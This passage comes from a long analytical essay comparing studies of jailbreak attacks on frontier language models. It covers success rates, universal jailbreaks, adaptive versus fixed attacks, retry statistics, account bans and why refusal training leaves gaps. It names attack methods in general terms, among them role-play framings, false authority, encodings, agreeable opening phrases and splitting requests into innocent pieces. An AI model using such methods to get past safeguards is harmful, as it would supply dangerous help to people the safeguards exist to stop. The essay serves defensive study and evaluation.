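| Secret checks | None tested | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

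RPO adds protective instructions to the model's prompt that have been automatically tuned against known attacks. Circuit Breakers retrains the model to stop when it starts producing harmful content. It is the closest of the 12 defences to refusal training, and it failed completely on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect models from new ones.

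The results are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is a poor predictor of how a defence will handle new ones. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% when the attack changed, on the same model and benchmark. The results are weaker evidence about jailbreak defences in general, because they cover only two, neither of which is a company's full production system.

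The results also give almost no indication of how hard each defence was to break. The team assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and deliberately set that question aside, arguing that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat it in a day. That standard suits cryptography, where some ciphers can't be broken in a lifetime. But a defence that takes a day on a cluster to break would still stop many people from getting weapons advice from a model.

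The attackers sometimes had help that a real attacker might lack. For instance, when attacking a detector, the search program could use the detector's confidence score for each attempt. But the human contestants often had less information and did better. On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants as a group succeeded every time, so a defence that withstands an automated search may still fail against a large group of people.

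### Fixed attacks on deployed models

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings, appeals to false authority, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

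The requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, plus cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight requests per subject. Combinations that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one subject.

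| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three in four of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5. The expert hadn't tuned them to any model, and tuning them to Grok would probably have raised the share. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a price of $24 for a universal jailbreak in cyberattacks, Grok's weakest subject. These prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, which took skilled people time to build, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating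 what a criminal would spend.

The random test found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 combinations, but it can't confidently exclude a share just below 0.3%. If a share $p$ of all combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.3%. On the rough assumption that the draws represent all 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert also found none, which makes such a large number less likely.

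The threshold for a universal jailbreak was also higher than it looks. Automated judges scored the answers, and a human check of 600 answers found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those errors were spread evenly across answers, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judges to record the required 75%. They probably weren't, since a detailed harmful answer is easier to recognise than a vague one. Still, the test could easily have rejected an attack that worked on most requests, and someone with a single dangerous question doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

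FAR.AI's largest omission was attacks that query the target repeatedly and adjust to its replies, which it left out because running them for so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say such methods can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says this was not the hardest possible test.

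Fable 5 also did better in a second count of fixed attacks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11*, by the security company 0DIN, reports that 130 jailbreaks in the company's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 11 worked on Claude Fable 5. The 11 is a minimum, because 0DIN had to stop testing when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June.

Newer models are not always safer against fixed attacks. The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but for each of the other four subjects they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks, so the companies ranked in the same order in both generations.

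FAR.AI's team needed a model that would comply with harmful requests, so it used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. This model wrote some of the test requests and produced the sample answers from which the team built its grading guides. Commercial models often refused even to rate the requests. Timm and colleagues don't give a price for jailbreaking DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

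Testers at the UK AI Security Institute do adjust their attacks, and they found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on research on more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. It also compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak, though only for certain kinds of malicious request. This is probably the same comparison as the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described, which is a 42-fold increase. The report adds that safeguards vary a lot between models.

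The 40-fold rise shows that at least one developer's defences improved. But it compares only two models, so it doesn't establish that defences will keep getting 40 times stronger every six months.

Later results are mixed. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic reported in January 2026 that human testers had found no universal jailbreak for a defensive method in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, although they did find narrower ones. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that it said produced universal jailbreaks, which the human testers had not found, against the best-defended systems. The attack later got past Anthropic's classifiers in the jailbreak-tax experiments.

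The institute also tested GPT-5.6 before its release in the summer of 2026. According to a summary of OpenAI's safety report by Penligent, a security vendor, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working over long tasks in which the model used tools to look for vulnerabilities and develop exploits, and they did not seem to reduce its skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them before the launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

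In the same summer, the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, while FAR.AI found none in 1,500 tries. Both results may be correct, because the tests differed. The institute's experts could study the model's replies and revise their attacks over hours, whereas FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance. FAR.AI also tested the released model, after OpenAI's repairs, using short exchanges and no tools. An attacker who starts today faces the repaired version but can adapt as the institute's experts did.

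Automated attacks that adapt provide more detailed evidence about Anthropic's models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an open-weight model without refusals as the attacker and gave it 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults and fraud to malware and child abuse. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four agreed. The study dates from June 2026, and Franco has since added Claude Fable 5.1.

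| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewording, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

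Fixed disguises almost never worked against the two models they were tested on, in nearly 47,000 attempts on each. This agrees with FAR.AI's result for Fable 5. The adaptive search did far better, with little effort. Against both Fable models, about half of its successes came at the first step, before it had made much use of feedback. Many successful attacks needed only a good cover story.

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 in the adaptive search nearly disappears among attempts that got a reply. Across the two main attacks, Fable 5 returned text 56.1% of the time, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage. However, a model trained to refuse normally writes a refusal, so an empty reply looks more like a classifier blocking the output. The results by subject fit that explanation. Attacks seeking help with exploit development, which Anthropic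 specifically meant Fable 5's classifiers to block, succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Franco says the study doesn't model production filters, but the models ran on a hosted service, where some of Anthropic's filters may have been active.

If classifiers did cause the empty replies, the rates for answered attempts come closer to measuring the trained model alone. Fable 5's refusals would then be about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8's to a persistent search, but much more resistant to one-off persuasion. The cause is a guess, but a test that recorded why each reply was empty could settle it.

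Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to persuade. Franco used a newer attacking model against it and has not rerun Fable 5 with that attacker, so he considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size. A stronger attacker can't easily explain why Fable 5.1 resisted some requests better than Fable 5 did. Under adaptive search, the attack success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, so the update apparently reduced one weakness while making another worse.

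### Public contests

Gray Swan pays members of the public to break anonymous models, which brings in more people and ideas than a single team would. In its contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, the hardest of the 24 models to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. Both models were on sale that month, and the attack success rates differed by a factor of 38.

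The company also publishes larger totals for 26 models, which participants broke 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts, a success rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once, so about three in four failed despite the incentive of prize money. Those who failed may have given up after a few messages, and the totals don't show how long anyone persisted.

In an earlier contest, in the spring of 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and the UK institute had people try to get 22 models working as agents to carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. Of 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 succeeded, or 3.4%. Another earlier contest, on prompt injection, which NIST helped to analyse, drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 people, and all 13 models failed at least once. The fall from 3.4% to 2.8% is not evidence of progress, since the models, tasks and players all changed.

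### Why the numbers disagree

If an attacker sends 40 messages for each of 50 harmful requests, and ten of the requests get one harmful answer each, the success rate is 0.5% per message, 20% per request and 100% per model. All three figures are correct, so the reported rate depends on which unit is used.

Published results mix these units. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports both a 100% attack success rate for Gray Swan's agent tests and a violation in one chat out of 25. The 100% must therefore count something larger than chats, such as agents that failed at least once. Gray Swan's break rates count each user message as an attempt, so someone who succeeds on the twentieth message of a conversation adds one break and 20 attempts. In Franco's adaptive search, an attempt is an entire search, which can involve many messages. Franco's 5.02% for Fable 5 and Gray Swan's 0.3%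 for GPT-6.1 Terra therefore don't show that GPT-6.1 Terra is 17 times safer.

| Test | Who or what attacks | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Programs and people, adapting with a large budget | Test cases broken, for each defence | Above 90% for most of 12 defences |
| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 fixed combinations | Combinations that work on at least 75% of requests in a subject | From 0 to 448 per model |
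| Franco | A program that adapts | Whole searches, one per request | 5.0% to 8.8% |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | Paid volunteers | Single messages | 0.3% to 11.4% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Experts who adapt | Systems with at least one vulnerability | Every system tested |

Letting an attack adapt makes a large difference to its success rate, but does not always raise it. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations of several turns. The attack success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% with conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points. But three of Amazon's models resisted conversations better than single messages. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was nearly 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on, a setting that makes the model think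 before answering. A company that buys a model through someone else's product may not know which setting it has, so a single figure for "Grok" could mislead it badly.

The studies also differ in what they attack. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested single defences on research models, while FAR.AI tested commercial services, including whatever filters and monitoring each company had attached. The 448 universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 are therefore evidence against Grok's refusal training, but its failure to find any for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can't be credited to RLHF alone.

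Measured attack success also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. Franco's five judges looked at the same 6,840 suspected successes, and the strictest confirmed 20.0% of them while the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. The combined success rate of the two main attacks against Fable 5.1 is 9.91% if one judge's vote is enough, 8.19% if four must agree and 4.11% if all five must. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough but better when the study requires three or more, while Fable 5 ranks safest under every rule.

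Judging an answer by its opening alone is less accurate. About a fifth of the confirmed successes that Franco sampled against Fable 5.1 opened like a refusal or a lecture, then gave the harmful content. In one, the model objected that the request described emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A checker that looks for apologies would score this answer as safe. People would also find it hard to judge, because a charity for abuse victims might publish much the same list.

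### Who can break what

The premise is best supported for attacks by skilled people with time to adapt. The UK institute's testers have broken every system they tried, and GPT-5.6, one of the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test, was broken within hours in testing before its release. No public result shows a deployed model resisting a determined expert team indefinitely. But these experts are rare, and some work closely with the developers, so their results better indicate what a state or a well-funded group could do than what a lone attacker could.

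Someone who copies jailbreaks from a forum can no longer break the refusals of the best-defended models, at least on the subjects their developers guard most closely. In 2023, the best copied prompts worked about 95% of the time on the leading models. By July 2026, 1,500 combinations of better techniques failed to produce a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A beginner with the right software could still have jailbroken Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than the price of a phone. Google has since released Gemini 4, and FAR.AI's prices don't apply to it.

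How well refusals withstand attack also depends on the subject of the request. Developers have put most of their effort into preventing help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and everyday harms get less protection. A stalker or fraudster may therefore get much more help from the same model than a would-be terrorist would. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 never helped with exploit development, but 45.6% of attacks succeeded when the request was about psychological manipulation.

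Attackers can also choose the model. Someone refused by Fable 5 can try Grok or download DeepSeek's model, and loses only whatever extra ability Fable 5 had. When several models can do a task equally well, the difficulty of getting help depends on the weakest safeguards on the market, and a strong refusal from another model mainly delays the attacker a little.

The effort needed to break a model's defences can change. Davies attributes the recent improvement to effort and investment, and sees no evidence that it came mainly from models getting smarter. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and say that every weakness they found belongs to a class of attack that other companies already defend against. If they are right, much of the difference between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 in July came from how much work the two companies had done, and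 SpaceXAI could narrow it with existing kinds of defence.

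## Why attackers have an advantage, and what defenders have in return

If SpaceXAI caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI, expert attackers could probably still break all three companies' models. Whether that will always be true depends on where the attackers' advantage comes from. They see a defence before they attack it, need only one success, and can try again after every failure. They can also choose from an enormous number of inputs, copy what worked for someone else, and use software to search for attacks. Some of these advantages are inherent, but defenders can reduce the others.

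### Who moves last

A developer has to build a defence before anyone can attack it, so attackers can study the finished defence and design an attack to fit. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is named after this problem. It also follows an old rule of cryptography by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

The attackers in that study had the last move against the 12 defences because a published defence doesn't change. A company that runs its own service can respond to an attack, and attackers then have to get past the new version. OpenAI blocked the UK institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 before launch, and Anthropic had a classifier against Amazon's technique within three weeks. Moving second is a permanent advantage only when the target can't change, as with weights that people have already downloaded. With a hosted model, how quickly each side moves matters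 more than who moves second.

Attackers are often faster than defenders. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers need about a year of work, with feedback from outside testers, to make a new safeguard reasonably robust. Developers therefore have to start long before they release the model that needs it. A patch for one known attack takes much less time, but a variation on the attack may get past it.

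### What a hundred tries can achieve

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In Gray Swan's November contest, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2.8%, the average in the company's larger totals, the chance is about 94%.

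These figures hold only if every request is equally easy to break, which is not the case. An average of 0.3% could also mean that a few requests succeed often and the rest never do. The table shows three imaginary models with the same average.

| How the 0.3% average arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 0.3% of the time | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
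| One request in ten succeeds 3% of the time, the rest never | 0.3% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Three requests in 1,000 always succeed, the rest never | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For a given average, equal rates are the worst case for the defender. So an attacker can expect at most 26% from 100 blind repetitions, though one who learns from each reply may do better.

Real models lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which attackers made many random variations of 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. Across all the prompts, the share that had not yet worked usually shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of tries.

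The reason is that the easy prompts break early. After $k$ tries, most prompts with a success rate well above $1/k$ have given way, and the survivors are mostly those with rates below $1/k$. Suppose the density of prompts with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. The share with rates below $1/k$ is then proportional to

$$\int_0^{1/k} p^{\,b-1}\,dp = \frac{k^{-b}}{b}$$

With $b = 0.4$, about 40% of the prompts that are still unbroken will remain so after ten times as many tries. An attacker who had broken 26% of all prompts after 100 tries would have broken about 71% after 1,000, compared with 95% if every prompt had the same chance of breaking on each try.

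Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Testers who allow only one try per request can therefore misjudge which attack is most dangerous.

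Even the power law may underestimate how often long attacks succeed. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) modelled repeating a request in the same words separately from rewording it. Each request has its own baseline resistance, and each new wording adds a random amount. Fitted to at most 100 wordings per request, the statistical model predicted success rates for up to 10,000. Extremely resistant requests were rarer than a power law implies, so long attacks succeed more often than a developer would expect from extending the curve of a short test. But Biroli used open language models with only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a hosted one.

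*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over many tries is meaningful only if the tries differ, which requires randomness in the prompt, the model or the defence. If an attacker sends the same prompt to a model that always gives the same answer, 100 tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

### One answer or a whole project

Attackers have a permanent advantage when one answer does all the harm, because they need to succeed only once. A single working exploit may be enough for a break-in, and an instruction hidden in an email only has to work once to delete a file. Making a weapon usually takes much more help, which is why Davies and the UK institute's other testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests.

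Suppose a project needs 50 good answers. If each message has a 0.3% chance of getting one, the attacker must send about 16,700 messages on average and then pick out the good answers, possibly without knowing the subject. With a jailbreak that works 75% of the time, the average falls to about 67 messages. A single success at the lower rate doesn't give the attacker such a jailbreak, because it may have depended on the wording of that one request or on chance.

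A long project is also harder to disguise. Gleave gives the example of someone who asks for help with a manufacturing process and then asks how to keep its exhaust from attracting the police. The attacker can split the work into innocent-looking questions, but then has to combine the answers without the model's help. This protects least against experts, who can combine them on their own.

### An enormous space and a small stock of ideas

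Attackers can type anything, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible strings of just 20 tokens, so no developer can test or train against more than a tiny fraction of them. This advantage is permanent, and some researchers have tried to prove from it that jailbreaks must exist. The advantage also grows as companies let models read longer inputs. Gleave says that training on a representative range of hostile conversations gets exponentially harder as the maximum length increases.

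But attackers can't try every possible attack either, and the attacks they find have a lot in common. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert put together by hand relied mostly on a small set of building blocks. Timm and colleagues compared success rates for Gemini and Grok across the five subjects and found that the expert and the random search did best in nearly the same places (a rank correlation of 0.93). Inexpensive random testing can therefore show a developer roughly where an expert will succeed. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods used the same 67 building blocks, and neither would have found a weakness that needed a new one.

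Attackers can also reuse each other's work. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have avoided this failure by testing its new model against the public prompt. Other developers do block widely shared prompts, so FAR.AI adapted most of its material instead of copying it. The underlying trick often still works after a developer blocks the exact wording.

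It is less clear how well attacks still transfer from one model to another. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, describes jailbreaks people found on small open models that transferred directly to leading commercial ones. Gleave says attacks computed from a model's weights now transfer less reliably because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. Tricks that resemble social engineering, such as a false claim of authority, depend less on the details of one network and probably transfer better.

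Sharing a jailbreak also has a drawback for attackers, because developers can read the same forum. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the best-defended models to zero-days, software flaws that are valuable because the vendor doesn't know about them. An attacker who has spent weeks finding one has good reason to keep it private, which means fewer people can use it.

Software can do much of the searching for attacks, though it has been less effective than it was with images. Nasr and colleagues note that simple programs needing little computation attacked image classifiers far better than people could, whereas skilled people still routinely beat programs at jailbreaking. One reason is that text can't be changed in the small, gradual steps that an algorithm could follow to a solution. The search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a string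 of 20 tokens.

Language models now make more flexible attackers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had leading models attack one another in 21 scenarios involving AI agents. The attacker's first message succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, but the success rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds, in which the attacker could see earlier replies and change its approach. Some of that increase may come from repetition alone, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone, so a developer who tests with a single attacker will miss many successful attacks.

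The attacker in that study kept a record of every round, while the defending model handled each message with no record of earlier ones. A company can remove that disadvantage by recording what each user has tried. It can also run the same attack software before release and train the model on the attacks it finds. Automation helps whichever side uses it more, and the developer has better access to the model.

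### What a company gains by hosting its model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withhold the weights from outsiders. It can also withhold the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which would show an attacker whether a failed attempt came close. Withholding them slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, because Boundary Point Jailbreaking works without the weights.

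The company also logs the attempts made on its service and can study all of them to improve its defences, while each attacker knows only about their own attempts and whatever others have published. The company can limit how fast each account sends messages as well. At one message a second, a search with 256,000 queries would take about three days, and someone might notice it in that time.

Account bans do even more to change the retry arithmetic. Suppose a company bans an account after 1% of its failed attempts, chosen at random, and never after a success. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, the attacker loses on average

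$$0.01 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

accounts for each harmful answer. At a success rate of 0.3%, the 50 answers in the earlier example would cost about 166 accounts. With a jailbreak that works 75% of the time, they would cost an average of 0.17, so one account would usually be enough. Gleave suggests that companies could require a deposit of perhaps $500, which a banned user would lose. The bill would then be about $83,000 for the attacker who relies on luck and $83 for the one with a good jailbreak.

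The 1% figure is invented, but it illustrates how bans make blind repetition harder to sustain while doing little against an attacker who already has a working method. Bans also make such a method harder to develop on the live service, because the search produces many failed attempts.

At present, bans are a weak defence. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers supply them. A deposit would help only if every new account required one.

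Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the UK institute's testers found some jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. An attacker who has the weights avoids the logs, limits and bans completely, but hosting probably explains only part of the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also put much more work into their safeguards than most developers of open models.

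Secrecy also has drawbacks for defenders. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that companies increasingly rely on complicated systems that outsiders can't examine, and change them without notice. Researchers then can't repeat one another's tests, and a defence may look strong because nobody has been able to study it properly.

### The precedent of image classifiers

The history of image recognition is the best reason to expect attackers to stay ahead. Researchers simplified the problem of defending classifiers against tiny changes to an image as much as they could. In a typical version, the attacker may change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and wins if the classifier gives the wrong label. Rando and colleagues call even this problem largely unsolved after a decade of work.

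Many defences appeared to work until someone attacked them properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, from 2020, describes breaking 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. Their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, but hadn't tailored the attacks well enough to each defence. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, so passing a standard set of tests couldn't establish that a defence worked.

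Rando and colleagues argue that language models make every part of the problem harder. "Harmful" has no formal definition, unlike a wrong label in image classification, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Defenders of image classifiers could use an algorithm to find the most damaging inputs and train on them. With text, the worst inputs often come from inventive people, so defenders mostly train on attacks they already know about. Measuring success is also harder, because a defence that filters output much as the automated judge does can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. When the paper appeared at a major conference in 2026, its title said the field was "not making any progress".

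That title goes further than the argument supports. Researchers who can't measure robustness well may overlook progress as easily as they imagine it. The difficulty of searching through text also hinders attackers as well as defenders. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they object that this progress is against typical attacks and that the worst case has barely improved.

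They also consider whether jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks, since an image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid producing certain material, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can get the same material in harmless-looking pieces, and that detectors that look inside the network for signs of trouble have failed against image attacks.

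Gleave worked on the problem for a decade and for most of that time was convinced that nobody would solve it. He now thinks defenders can have the advantage, "with the right technologies", when the attacker wants detailed help over many messages. Someone attacking an image classifier needs only one wrong label, which they can get by adding noise too faint to see. A jailbroken model has to understand the harmful request and keep working on it for thousands of tokens without being detected by any monitor, so the defender gets many chances to catch it.

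This is a good objection to the analogy, but it mostly supports monitoring and gives little reason to think that refusal training alone will stop attackers. Gleave also says that enough effort will still produce a universal jailbreak for any current model, which agrees with Rando and colleagues about the worst case. They ask whether an attack exists, while he is more interested in how much work it takes to find and use one.

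### When both sides add computing power

Howe, McKenzie, Gleave and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested how robustness changes as attackers and defenders use more compute. They mostly used language models as classifiers, such as spam detectors, because a classifier's mistakes are easy to identify. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters.

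The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added the resulting examples to its training data and trained it again. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models without this training were not consistently harder to attack.

The team then worked out how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, given how much the defender had spent on training. For a model of fixed size, the results roughly follow

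$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computing power, $D$ is the defender's and $s$ is the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This forecast assumes that a trend found in fairly small spam-detection models also holds for much larger models that write free text. It also assumes that defenders train against roughly the attacks they will face. After the team trained models against hostile strings at the end of a prompt, larger models kept most of their protection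 when the string was moved slightly earlier, but no model was reliably protected when it was moved to the beginning.

The slope also leaves out how often each side has to repeat its work. In one test, attacks that each used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of that compute, they succeeded less than 10% of the time. The training used ten times as much compute as one attack, but the defender did it only once, while the attacker had to run a new attack for every example. A universal jailbreak would remove the defender's advantage, because the attacker would need to find it only once.

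*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of language models, measured the computing power needed to make a model comply with half of a set of harmful requests. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, this rose 20-fold for a search that uses the model's weights, but only 2.8-fold for ready-made jailbreak templates. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from the computing power needed to run a model 14 times as large. The templates still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten tries, so a sensible attacker would use them.

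The study also shows that more training, including RLHF, doesn't always make a model more robust. Tülu 3 is a family of open models released at successive stages of training. An attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt succeeded on 42% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 75% after preference training with DPO and 79% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The rewriting attack succeeded less often against a version of Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning aimed at safety than against the ordinary version (75% versus 98%), but the search that uses the weights succeeded more often (67% versus 36%). These are small models, and better-designed training might avoid the problem.

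Attackers' budgets will probably grow too. Gleave expects people to put more work into jailbreaks as models become more capable, because a successful jailbreak will be worth more. Spending $14,000 to find one makes little sense for someone who wants help with phishing emails, but it could be worthwhile for someone who wants to break into a bank.

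## Why refusal training leaves gaps

Attackers can exploit only the weaknesses a model has, whatever their resources. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that these weaknesses come from how refusal training works, so more care or more data of the same kind would not remove them. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2023. To support a conclusion about RLHF, an explanation has to identify a cause that RLHF can't change, and it has to apply to today's leading models, not only to the small open ones whose internals researchers can study.

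### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 by exploiting two general weaknesses, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. The model can then refuse only by disobeying an instruction that looks harmless, or by writing a continuation that would almost never appear in its pretraining text.

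If the conflict makes such prompts work, removing it should make them fail. Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests. When they told GPT-4 to open its reply with a phrase that implied agreement, it gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Wording rules that made a refusal hard to express worked on 25% of the requests, and the reversed rules worked on none. These gaps are only five and eight requests, so the exact rates mean little, but both results fit the explanation. Claude v1.3 was harder to trick this way, and asking it for an agreeable opening never worked.

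Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. This can make a more capable model easier to attack. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a common text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and GPT-3.5 to only 3%. GPT-3.5 was safer mainly because it couldn't make sense of the encoded text.

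Safety training against one kind of attack can stop that kind and still leave a model vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play prompt in the test, including a harmless question in the same format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict is part of the RLHF objective itself, which balances reward against staying close to the original model. But this trade-off need not favour the attacker. When $\beta$, the weight on staying close, is small, a reward even one point higher for refusing than for complying can make compliance extremely rare. An attack succeeds only if the reward model gives refusing too small a lead on the attack prompt, or if the trained network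 departs from the ideal policy there. Both are failures to generalise, so competing objectives may be less of a separate cause than the name suggests.

Both weaknesses can also arise without RLHF. The conflict can arise whenever a method teaches a model both to obey and to refuse, and the mismatch whenever a method fine-tunes on a narrower range of text than pretraining. Poor performance on unfamiliar inputs is a problem for neural networks in general.

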